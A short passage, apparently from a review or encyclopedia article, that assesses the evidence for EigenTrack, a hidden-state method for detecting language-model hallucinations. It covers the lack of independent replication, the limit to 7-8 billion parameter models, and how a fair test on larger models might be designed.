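No one appears to have independently replicated EigenTrack yet. Ettori's thesis and the summary of his Milan thesis contain the same results as the original paper, so all three count as one set of experiments.

The largest models in those experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Ettori acknowledges that the method has not been tested on models with hundreds of billions. Results may not carry over to other sizes. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used hidden states to detect hallucinations and found that the most informative point in the text depended on model size. A fair test on a larger model would therefore compare EigenTrack with static classifiers at several points in the answer, not only at the last window.
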